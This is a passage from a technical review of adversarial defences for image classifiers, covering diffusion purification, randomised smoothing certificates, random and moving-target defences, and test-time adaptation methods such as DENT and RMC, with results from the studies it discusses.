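Slow purifiers also take a long time to test. Du and colleagues report that a 100-step attack can take several days against some of them, and that a standard evaluation of the energy-based purifier takes 13 minutes per image. Researchers therefore use a few hundred images and as few random draws as they can. In one of Du and colleagues' checks, three runs of the same attack on the same 60 images gave DiffPure scores of 48%, 57% and 58% with one purification per image. Averaging 50 purifications narrowed the range to 55–58%.

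### Evidence that a purifier removes attacks

A purifier's designers can check with little computation whether it only hides its gradient. If they hold the random draws fixed and change a pixel slightly, the loss should change by the amount the computed gradient predicts. *Keep It Real* also replaces the gradient with random noise and runs the attack again. For the Hyperprior compressor at 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% after 400 steps with the supposedly true gradient and 79.22% after 400 steps in random directions, so the gradient was no more useful to the attacker than noise. An attack that used a trained stand-in reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

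An attack on a purifier needs a correct gradient, and it has to run until more steps and more random draws no longer reduce accuracy. It should reduce accuracy more than adversarial images transferred from other purifiers do, and it should bring accuracy close to zero when very large perturbations are allowed. An attack that fails either test is too weak to provide much evidence about the purifier's robustness.

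To show that a purifier removes an attack, researchers would then have to compare the purified attack image with the purified clean image, using the same random draws for both. If the attack is gone, the two outputs should be almost identical, and the classifier should give them the same label. Liu and Wei's measurements are close to this test, but they used many small variations around an image. A purifier can shrink nearly all of those variations and still let through the one an attacker wants, so the comparison needs the strongest attack available. Robust accuracy also shouldn't drop much when the attacker knows the draws. DiffPure's 16.8% suggests it removes some attacks, but far fewer than its usual score implies.

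Even if purification removed the adversarial perturbation completely, the classifier would still make its ordinary mistakes, and purification adds more. With DiffPure, the classifier gets about 11% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the test set attack needs about nine tries to find an error, compared with 19 without purification. Resending the image may not produce the same error, because the purifier draws new random numbers each time.

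## Does randomness make a classifier more secure?

A defence can add random noise to an image, or apply a randomly chosen transformation, each time the classifier runs. One such defence has a mathematical proof of robustness. Most of the others are supported only by test results, and many of those results get worse when the attacker averages over the random draws or tries again.

### Randomised smoothing

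Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that takes a vote. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the winner of that vote. The largest change that their proof covers, called the certified radius, is

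$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, and $p_B$ is the share that receive the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The radius uses the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could move a single value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by about 8/255 each.

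Suppose $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, so

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.33+2.33)\approx 1.16.$$

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that could have produced that vote. If 99% of the noisy copies of a cat picture come out as "cat", the worst case is that the other 1% all lie beyond a flat boundary on the side towards which the attacker pushes. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, that boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the picture, a distance of 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. An attacker who moves the picture by less than this leaves more than half of the noisy copies on the near side, so "cat" still wins. A classifier with exactly that boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

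The argument holds for any original classifier, including networks of any size. But nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They used a cautious lower bound, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, this method can't certify a radius above about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

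More noise allows a larger certified radius but obscures more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained the original classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images often misclassifies noisy ones. On ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, their smoothed classifier was right on 67% of clean images, and on 49% it was right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, it was right on 44% of clean images, and on 12% it was right with a certified radius of at least 3.

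### Removing the noise before the vote

Another method, denoised smoothing, cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did this with a diffusion model and a classifier that others had already trained. They found the step in the diffusion model's schedule where the noise level matched $\sigma$, then used the model to remove all the noise in a single pass.

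DiffPure uses the same components but removes the noise gradually. For smoothing, Carlini and colleagues found that a single step usually works better, although its output is blurrier. Each gradual step adds a little fresh noise, so the model loses information about the original and replaces it with convincing details, sometimes from the wrong class. A newer gradual method that adds no noise along the way did better than the single step, raising a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0% at $\sigma=0.5$.

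The table shows certified accuracy, the percentage of ImageNet test images that a classifier gets right with a certificate covering the stated change. The third column gives the best figure that Carlini and colleagues list for any earlier method.

| Change covered ($\ell_2$) | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
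| 2.0 | 19 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

The gain is large for small changes to an image but disappears for large ones, probably because the diffusion model adds more detail that wasn't in the original when it has to remove more noise. Part of the gain comes from training the classifier on extra data. But even without extra data, a network briefly retrained on denoised images certified 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier method that also used none.

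Later work tries to reduce the harm from invented details. Jang and Kim (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, found that a classifier's confidence helps identify denoised images that no longer show what the original did. They used confidence to choose images for retraining, and report the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at every radius they tested. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between the images a classifier was trained on and those the denoiser produces.

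Smoothing is still slow. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art in certification, but puts the usual number of noisy copies in the tens or hundreds of thousands. At the speed Carlini and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, processing 100,000 copies of one small image takes about two minutes on a data-centre graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to speed this up. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids random noise altogether by using networks that limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input, so its certificates hold with certainty. It argues that smoothing's small chance of a false certificate, typically kept below 0.1%, makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strict as a general rule, since most deployed systems have larger sources of error than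 one false certificate in a thousand.

### Certificates for a defence that adjusts to the input

Many test-time defences adjust their computation to each image, which makes it hard to prove anything about them. For instance, some researchers tried to choose the noise level separately for each image. The usual proof assumes that the noise level stays the same, but an attacker who alters the image may also alter the noise level.

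Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify a defence that works in several steps, each of which may depend on the results of earlier ones. They borrowed the mathematics of differential privacy, which limits how much a noisy output can reveal about the exact input. If an output reveals little about small differences between two images, then small differences can't change the prediction much either. For two steps with noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the certified radius is the same as for a single step whose noise level $\sigma$ satisfies

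$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

For example, a defence can replace one noisy copy of the image at $\sigma=0.5$ with two copies at about 0.71 each. Averaging the two would reduce the noise to 0.5, so the defence loses nothing by using two, and it can use the first copy to decide what to do with the second.

Lyu and colleagues use the first look to choose which parts of the image matter, and mask the rest. If an attacker may change every colour value by a small amount, as in most benchmarks, masking a pixel removes the attacker's influence there, so the second look needs less noise everywhere. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the noise in the second look falls from 0.71 to about 0.35. Masking doesn't reduce the noise needed against an attacker whose change is limited in $\ell_2$ norm, because that attacker could concentrate the whole change on the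 remaining pixels.

The benefit depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. In a test designed to favour masking, Lyu and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 pictures onto background photographs nine times their size. Their method's clean accuracy at $\sigma=1$ was 56.3%, compared with 41.3% for the best alternative. Without the backgrounds, a fixed mask did slightly better at two of the three noise levels. In a more natural task, deciding whether the mouth in a photograph of a face is slightly open, certified accuracy at a budget of about one colour step rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the largest gain was 1.6 percentage points. The method also took longer to run, at 26 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 12.

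Lyu and colleagues suggest that extensions of their theory might one day be used to certify purifiers, or defences that update a model on each input. Their own system keeps its parameters fixed in use. It adjusts to each image but would treat the same image the same way later, so it is still a static model in Goodfellow's terms.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate doesn't help on images the classifier already gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier fails to give the right answer on 8.8% of clean images, so the test set attack needs about 11 tries. The classifier may also certify its wrong answer. It can also certify a wrong answer on an adversarial image outside the original's certified radius, because the defender sees only the altered image and computes a new radius around it.

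The certificate covers only changes that are small in the stated norm. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes most of its pixel values, some by a lot, so the total change usually exceeds the certified $\ell_2$ radius. Researchers have extended smoothing to rotations and other norms, but each kind of change needs its own proof.

These radii mostly fail to cover even the standard benchmark attack, which can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a total $\ell_2$ change of about 1.74. No method in Carlini and colleagues' comparison certified more than 40% of images even at a radius of 1. The gap widens with image size, because the same small change to every value adds up to a larger total. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.16 covers a change to every value only if each changes by less than one colour step. Several theoretical results show that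 this dependence on image size is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions.

The vote can also fail to produce an answer. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains when no class wins clearly, which happened on 12% of clean ImageNet photographs with 100 noisy copies of each and on 1% with 10,000. They point out that an attacker can make it abstain most of the time by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a change inside the certified radius. *Position* (2025) concludes that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

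Within its limits, though, a certificate is worth more than a high score against known attacks, because no cleverer attack can overturn it. It guarantees the outcome of an ideal vote with unlimited copies. A deployed classifier uses only a small sample of those copies, so its result can differ from the guaranteed one.

### Random changes without a proof

Most random defences don't take a vote over enough random draws to prove that a prediction is robust. They rotate, resize or distort the image at random, and their designers hope that the attacker can't prepare for every possibility. Since 2018, the standard way to attack them has been expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over random draws. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) found that attackers rarely need EOT.

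They took five random defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT and attacked them again with one random draw per step. The attack succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against the defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, 200 gradient computations per image were enough, compared with 30,000 in the earlier attack. An attack that takes many small steps already averages over the draws, because each step uses a new one. Averaging within each step mattered only when the noise was heavy. Against noise with $\sigma=0.5$, a targeted attack with 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for one with 1,000 single-draw steps.

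A defender could add more randomness, but then the classifier makes more mistakes on clean images. The usual remedy is to train it on randomly altered images until it learns to ignore the alterations. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence, because an attacker can also ignore the alterations if they don't change the classifier's answer.

They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. One class clusters around −1 and the other around +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier checks the sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1. With a noise level of 1 and an attack budget of 0.5, Gao and colleagues' formulas give the following percentages.

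| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random shift | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Random shift, retraining and a large vote | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of right answers a classifier keeps under attack, shown in the last column. By that measure, the random shift makes the classifier more robust, and retraining and voting remove the gain. But the middle column shows that the shifted classifier is right less often under attack than the undefended one. It keeps a larger share of its right answers only because it had already lost many of the fragile ones before the attack.

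The same thing happened with real photographs. Gao and colleagues tested up to six of the 25 random transformations in a defence called BaRT. Retraining brought accuracy on clean images back above 90%, and attacks then succeeded almost every time. The pattern was similar when they added noise as in smoothing, though more of the protection remained. In the toy example, a large vote restores the original classifier exactly because that classifier is linear, and Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged. The example therefore doesn't contradict the proof for smoothing. A neural network has a more irregular boundary, and there the vote can remove small pockets of error.

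Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from the defences they broke in 2020 that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for using it.

### An attacker who keeps trying

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, identify a weakness of random classifiers that ordinary tests miss. Those tests usually count one answer per image, but an attacker can send the same image again and may get a different answer. If the classifier is right with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, it is right on all $N$ tries with probability $p^N$. With $p=0.99$ and $N=100$, that is about 0.37, so a classifier that looks 99% reliable has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 tries.

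Smoothing has this weakness too, despite its certificate. Each time it runs, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of returning something other than the true winner. For an image at that limit, 1,000 tries would have a 63% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. Lucas and colleagues tested smoothing on CIFAR-10 with votes of various sizes, up to the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, and in every case accuracy fell as the attacker made more tries. The fall must come mainly from images with a close vote, since a class that typically wins 99 votes in 100 will almost never lose.

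Lucas and colleagues propose fixing the random seed, the number from which software generates its random draws. The classifier then adds the same noise every time, so it always gives the same answer for the same image. They argue that this sacrifices little robustness. Against projected gradient descent, smoothing with fixed noise was as robust as smoothing with fresh noise once the vote included about five copies. Fixing the seed also barely affected an older purifier, which adds noise and then uses a model to make the image more like natural ones.

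DiffPure lost more accuracy when its noise was fixed. Under attack, it had 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed seed and 83% when it alternated between two, while three seeds were as good as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the denoising, but their attack was too weak to support this. DiffPure classifies only about 89% of clean images correctly, so the attack barely reduced its accuracy when the noise was fresh. Stronger attacks have since reduced it to between 42% and 47%.

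The 16.8% that Liu and colleagues measured when the attacker knows the random draws points the other way. They tested DiffPure with a smaller denoiser and varied how much the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knows in advance | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| No random draws | 47.27 |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41 |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25 |
| All random draws | 16.80 |

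Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part, but the denoiser also draws noise. If their fixed seed left those later draws random, their test was close to the one in the second row, where the loss is also small. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew 128 possible sets of draws but not which one the purifier would use. A change aimed at all 128 raised the classifier's loss much less than a change aimed at the set the purifier used. So for this purifier, unpredictability does protect an image on a single try.

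Smoothing depends less on secrecy than DiffPure does because it averages over many draws of noise, while DiffPure uses only one. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging can even out a network's sharp weaknesses, whereas a single draw only moves them somewhere the attacker can't predict. This would explain why fixing the noise made so little difference to smoothing in Lucas and colleagues' tests. However, a fixed seed that the attacker knows voids the certificate, because the attacker can then search for a change that defeats those particular noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open why their attacks gained so little from a known seed.

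They also want fixed seeds because random defences are hard to test. When a classifier always gives the same answer, an evaluator can search a grid within a small slice of the permitted changes for errors that a gradient attack misses. They tried this on k-winners-take-all, a defence that obfuscates its gradient. One run of projected gradient descent found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid search found 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. This is a good reason to publish a fixed version of a random defence for testing, even if the deployed version stays random.

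### Does a fixed seed help against repetition?

According to Lucas and colleagues' inequality, a random classifier does no better over $N$ tries than its fixed counterpart. This holds only on average, though they present it as if it held for each image. If a random classifier gets an image right 99% of the time, it has a 37% chance of getting it right on all of 100 random tries. Once the defender fixes a seed, the classifier gets the image right either every time, with a probability of 99%, or never. Fixing the seed is therefore far better on average, but with an unlucky seed the classifier gets that image wrong on every try.

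Fixing the seed helps an attacker who can choose any picture and wants many errors. Suppose that every picture has a 99% chance of being classified correctly. Against the random classifier, the attacker causes errors on 1% of queries, whichever pictures they send. Fixing the seed turns this into permanent errors on about 1% of pictures. The attacker finds one of these after about 100 tries and repeats it, which gives an error rate of 99% over 10,000 queries. Fixing the seed does help the defender if the attacker is limited to one picture and needs only one error.

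Real classifiers fall between these cases. For some pictures, a random classifier's most likely answer is wrong, so it errs on them at least half the time, as Goodfellow pointed out. The choice of seed then matters less, because the attacker will look for such pictures under either arrangement.

### The case for mixing classifiers

Game-theoretic results are more favourable to randomness. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair of choices that neither side would want to change after seeing the other's. The paper proves that none exists if neither side may randomise and the attacker is penalised even slightly for altering inputs.

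No fixed classifier is the most robust against every possible attack, because the attacker and the defender can each respond to the other's best choice. An attacker penalized for changing inputs alters only those close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. Many of the inputs just across the boundary are then altered members of the other class, so the defender can reduce errors by relabeling that region. After that, the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case error.

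A random mixture of two classifiers can be more secure than either one alone. Suppose an attacker can make one of two changes to an image, one that fools only classifier A or one that fools only classifier B. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker picks the matching change and succeeds every time. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each query, either change succeeds only half the time.

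Pinot and colleagues built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 and reported 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, against 42% for adversarial training. They measured both figures themselves, and adversarial training alone has since reached 73.71%, so their theorem supports mixing better than their experiment does. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, extended the theory to let the attacker randomise too. They proved that the game then always has approximate equilibria, and gave the first methods for training a near-optimal mixture.

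The two sides' mathematical results are compatible because they apply to different games. In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses one altered version of each input, the defender then draws a classifier, and the score is the average error. Lucas and colleagues let the attacker resend an input and count a single error as a win. In the coin-toss example, the mixture halves the attacker's success on one try, but an attacker with ten tries succeeds at least once with a probability of 99.9%. Pinot and colleagues try to represent a limit on queries with a penalty based on the share of inputs the attacker alters, but that penalty doesn't rise when the attacker resends the same altered input.

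The right contest to consider depends on how much a failed try hurts the attacker. At a guarded door, where the first rejection may lead to an arrest, cutting the chance of entry from 100% to 50% is a real gain. For someone uploading fake images from anonymous accounts, the same cut means about one extra upload. Mixing also helps a defender who mainly cares about the total number of wrong answers, because the attacker in the coin-toss example can never push the error rate on that image above half.

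Repeated queries give the attacker information as well as extra chances. Gao and colleagues note that random pre-processing hinders an attacker who has few queries and knows little about the defence. With more queries, the attacker may be able to work out which transformations the defence uses and then average over them on a private copy, unless the defender keeps changing the set.

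## Does changing the model during deployment stop attackers?

Goodfellow's central recommendation was to keep changing a classifier during deployment so that attackers can't keep exploiting the same mistake. Engineers have tried replacing the model on a schedule and letting it learn from the inputs it receives. To stop these attackers, a change has to come before they have made much use of a known mistake, and it has to remove that mistake without creating others that are just as easy to find.

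### Replacing the model on a schedule

Security engineers call a system that keeps changing its configuration a moving target defence. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, designed one for devices such as driver-assistance systems. A manufacturer normally installs the same model in every car and leaves it alone until the next software update. An attacker can therefore buy one car, extract the model and prepare attacks that work on all of them. Song and colleagues' system, fMTD, gives each car its own models:

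1. Copy the factory model 20 times and add random numbers to each copy's parameters.
2. Retrain each copy on the original training images until its accuracy stops improving.
3. Classify every new image with the copies and return the most common answer.
4. If the copies disagree, treat the image as a possible attack and, if a person is available, ask them to classify it.

Retraining 20 copies of a road-sign classifier took about 45 minutes on a small onboard computer, so an electric car could replace its oldest copies with new ones while charging overnight.

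Adversarial images that always fooled the original model fooled a newly trained one only 7% to 17% of the time, depending on the dataset. With the best settings, the vote correctly classified 98% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and road signs. The alarm was less useful because, at its most sensitive setting, the copies gave different labels to more than 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

However, Song and colleagues built all their attacks on the factory model alone, and mostly used the smallest change that would fool it, although they found that larger changes transfer more often. They also assume that the attacker has the training images and knows how the car makes its copies. Such an attacker could make 20 separate copies and look for an image that fools all of them. That image would probably fool many of the car's copies too.

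*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) adds a limit on how long its models stay in use. The system keeps a pool of ten altered and retrained copies of a classifier, nine of them adversarially trained in the CIFAR-10 version. A detector sends unusual-looking images to the adversarially trained copies and the rest to the ordinary one, and the system returns the prediction of the most confident copy in the chosen group. After 1,000 queries, it discards the pool and switches to another prepared in advance.

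To test this, Amich and colleagues searched for images that fooled the first pool and sent the same images to the next four pools. About 13% of the attacks still worked on handwritten digits, but about 79% did on CIFAR-10, so retrained copies of one model can share most of their weaknesses.

Even if each new pool removed every known mistake, the new pool would come too late to stop the test set attack. The CIFAR-10 version gets about 17% of clean images wrong, so an attacker who sends ordinary images needs about six tries to find a mistake. Within one pool, the same image always gets the same answer. If nobody else is using the system, the attacker can repeat the mistake for the pool's remaining 994 queries, for an error rate above 99%. On digits, where the system gets only 0.4% of clean images wrong, the error rate would still be about 77%. To limit this attack on CIFAR-10, the defender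 would have to replace the pool every few queries.

Amich and colleagues also report 52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent, against 14% for an adversarially trained network, at a budget almost ten times the usual one. But they computed the gradients on the base model, not on the pool, so this was a transfer attack. A single gradient step reduced accuracy further, to 47%, probably because the longer attack overfitted to the base model.

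### Learning from the inputs

In *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) proposed DENT, which adjusts the model to each batch of images before classifying it. The system has no labels for these images, so it tries to make the model more confident. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c ,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. If the model gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the entropy is 0.67. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at complete certainty it is zero. DENT works as follows:

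1. Run the original model on a batch of 128 images and compute the entropy of its answers.
2. Use the gradient of the entropy to adjust the settings that scale and shift the network's internal signals, leaving its other parameters alone.
3. Repeat this several times. The strongest version takes six steps and gives every image its own settings.
4. Return the adjusted model's answers, then restore the original settings before the next batch.

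Wang and colleagues argued that this lets the defender move last. DENT adapts again each time the attacker alters the image, so the attacker's gradient is always one update out of date. On CIFAR-10, they reported that DENT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 82.3% for one adversarially trained network and from 43.2% to 71.8% for another.

Making the model more confident does not alone correct its mistakes. If an attack has made "dog" the most likely answer for a picture of a cat, reducing the entropy makes "dog" even more likely. Any correction probably comes from a second term in the strongest version's objective, which favours spreading a batch's answers evenly over the classes. If the model has classified too many images as "dog", this term pushes some of them towards other classes.

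DENT also changes less than its designers suggest, because the model returns to its original settings after every batch. They say that an attacker "cannot hit the same defense twice", but an attacker who controls a whole batch and finds one that fools the model can send it again and get the same answers. In Goodfellow's terms, DENT is a static model that classifies batches instead of single images.

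Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), a design from 2020, keeps the changes it makes to the model, so the model is slightly different for each new image. It learns from labelled examples, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. The defender stores the training images and attacked versions of them, about 250,000 images in total for CIFAR-10. When a new image arrives, the system finds the 1,024 stored images whose features in the network are most similar to the new image's, retrains the network on them and then classifies the new image. If an attacked image of a cat is close to stored attacked images of cats, the retraining should restore the right answer.

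### How to attack a model that learns

Chen and colleagues describe attacks on such defences as a game with three moves:

1. The attacker receives a batch of clean images with their labels and alters each image within the budget.
2. The defender receives the altered images without labels and learns a new model.
3. A referee counts how many of these altered images the new model gets right.

The attacker knows the original model, the training data and the learning procedure, but not the random numbers that the defender draws after the attacker has submitted its inputs. With a defence such as RMC, which keeps its changes to the model from one round to the next, the attacker and defender act over many rounds. Chen and colleagues made the attack harder in this setting by hiding the updated models from the attacker.

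Let $U'$ be the altered batch and $\Gamma(U')$ the model that the defender learns from it. The attacker wants to find

$$\max_{U'} L\big(\Gamma(U'),\,U'\big),$$

with every image within the budget. The altered batch appears twice because the defender both learns from it and classifies it. The defender's learning is itself a search for good parameters, so the attacker faces one optimisation nested inside another. To find out exactly what brightening one pixel would do, the attacker would have to repeat the defender's learning with that pixel changed.

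An attacker can try to get around this defence by attacking the current model, running a copy of the defence on the resulting images to get a new model, attacking that model, and repeating. But this process may not converge, because images that fool the third model may lead the defence to a fourth model that they do not fool. Chen and colleagues therefore advise attacking a set of models that the defender might learn. Because adversarial images often transfer between models, a batch that fools the whole set will probably fool the model the defender actually learns.

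Their greedy model space attack builds up this set as it goes. If $F_0$ is the original model and $F_1$ to $F_i$ are the models learned from the attacker's earlier attempts, the next batch maximises the average loss over all of them:

$$\max_{U'}\;\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i}L(F_j,\,U').$$

Another version concentrates on whichever model the batch fools least. After a few rounds, the attacker submits the batch that did the most damage.

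The table gives Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The third column shows accuracy when they built the attack on the static model and transferred it to the full defence. For every batch, DANN trains a new network to represent clean training images and attacked images in the same way.

| Defence | Static model | Transferred AutoAttack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0 | 94.2 | 8.0 |
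| RMC, adversarially trained network | 44.3 | 77.9 | 39.6 |
| DANN | 0.0 | 66.6 | 5.5 |
| DENT, most robust of seven networks | 58.0 | 64.4 | 59.3 |
| DENT, least robust of seven networks | 39.7 | 44.8 | 39.1 |

Attacking a set of models mattered most against DANN, which still had 54.0% accuracy when the attacker targeted one model at a time. RMC made the adversarially trained network less robust. There was already a warning sign in the weaker tests, where RMC with the ordinary network correctly classified 93.1% of clean images but 97.6% of images altered by a transferred attack. The stored examples included images attacked in the same way, so an altered image's neighbours may have revealed its true class.

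DENT appeared to improve the seven networks by 21 to 27 points when AutoAttack was run directly against the adapting model. Under Chen and colleagues' strongest attacks, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.4. They used 1,000 images, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The nested optimisation hardly hindered attacks on DENT. When Chen and colleagues made projected gradient descent search for confident mistakes, running it on the static model worked about as well as the attacks on sets of models. AutoAttack tends to stop just past the decision boundary, where DENT's update can easily change the answer. If the model is already confident in the wrong class, the entropy is close to zero and DENT has little to adjust. Wang and colleagues had also transferred attacks from the static model, but without searching for confident mistakes. On an ordinary network,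 DENT's accuracy was 82.5% against these transferred attacks and 21.2% against AutoAttack run on the adapting model.

In another test by Chen and colleagues, the attacker collected up to 256 images, altered them, sorted them by their true labels and sent them in batches. DENT's accuracy fell to between 35.0% and 51.8%, 2.5 to 7.7 points below the static models. Chen and colleagues say that this can "completely break" DENT, but the adversarially trained networks underneath still gave substantial protection. The sorting probably worked because each batch contained only about half of the classes, and DENT, which tends to spread its predictions evenly across all classes, pushed some images towards classes that were not there.

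### Retraining with secret random numbers

One defence in Chen and colleagues' study clearly outperformed its static counterpart. After each batch arrives, the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch, using fresh random numbers. The attacker trained ten such networks, built images to fool all of them and sent the images to a new one. The new network classified 54.1% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 45.3% for a fixed network, and 94.3% of the handwritten digits, against 86.6%.

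The new network appears to learn nothing from the batch, which has no labels. The gain therefore comes from the attacker not knowing which network will classify the images, and the defender could train the networks in advance, as Morphence-2.0 does. This is still a random static model in Goodfellow's terms, because the recipe never changes. The study's best result is thus stronger evidence for keeping the network secret than for continually changing it.

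The size of the gain is also uncertain. It fell from 27 points under transferred AutoAttack to 9 under the strongest attack, and an attacker with more than ten practice networks might reduce it further. Training the small network took 110 passes through the training data, which would be far too slow for most services to repeat for every batch. Its accuracy is about 20 points below that of the best fixed network on RobustBench, although that network is much larger.

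### Adapting vision-language models

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of defences for models such as CLIP, distinguishes methods that update parameters at test time from "training-free" methods that don't. Many recent CLIP defences are training-free. Malik and colleagues, for example, add a little noise to the image, then more, and measure how far CLIP's internal representation moves each time. The relative increase determines how strongly they correct the image. They also shift the image slightly and check whether the answers change, to decide whether to correct it at all. The defence adjusts to each image, but the rule for adjusting it is fixed, so an attacker can study it like any other static model.

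Test-time prompt tuning changes part of the model. It typically makes altered copies of the image and adjusts the numbers that represent the words around "cat" in a description such as "a photo of a cat" until the model's answers become more confident. This is close to what DENT does. In *Backdoor as Probe*, a version called R-TPT has 82.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 58.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 53.7% and 28.6% for the paper's own method. The paper's method is slightly ahead on ImageNet, with 60.7% against 60.0%. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* criticises R-TPT for using a lot of computation and memory.

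Both papers propose defences that compete with R-TPT, so their comparisons are not independent re-tests. R-TPT's high scores are hard to attribute to bias because competitors reported them, but the attacks may have been too weak. DENT's history suggests testing R-TPT on images that CLIP gets confidently wrong, built against the range of prompts that the tuning might produce.

### Keeping up with new types of attack

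A model that keeps learning might cope with attacks its designers did not foresee. Wang and colleagues point out that engineers have to retrain static defences when attackers change their methods. They hoped DENT would adapt to each attack as it arrived, and suggested that methods for adapting to several unfamiliar kinds of data might help against several attackers at once.

Engineers could also update the model more slowly, adding each new type of attack to its training as it appears. They would have to notice the attack, label examples of it and check that the update had not weakened protection against older attacks. Until the update arrived, the attacker could keep repeating whatever worked. An update aimed at one type of altered image may also fail to correct the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, and the test set attack relies only on those mistakes.

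Automatic updates avoid the wait, but Wang and colleagues warn that a model that keeps changing may drift, which would make it hard to certify or deploy. They leave open the question of when the system should reset the model.

### Corrupting the model through its inputs

A static classifier treats each input separately, so an attacker's images cannot change the answers that other people get. Updating the classifier during deployment removes this protection. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that update a deployed model to help it cope with natural changes such as fog or camera noise. It showed that an attacker could make these methods misclassify another person's unaltered image.

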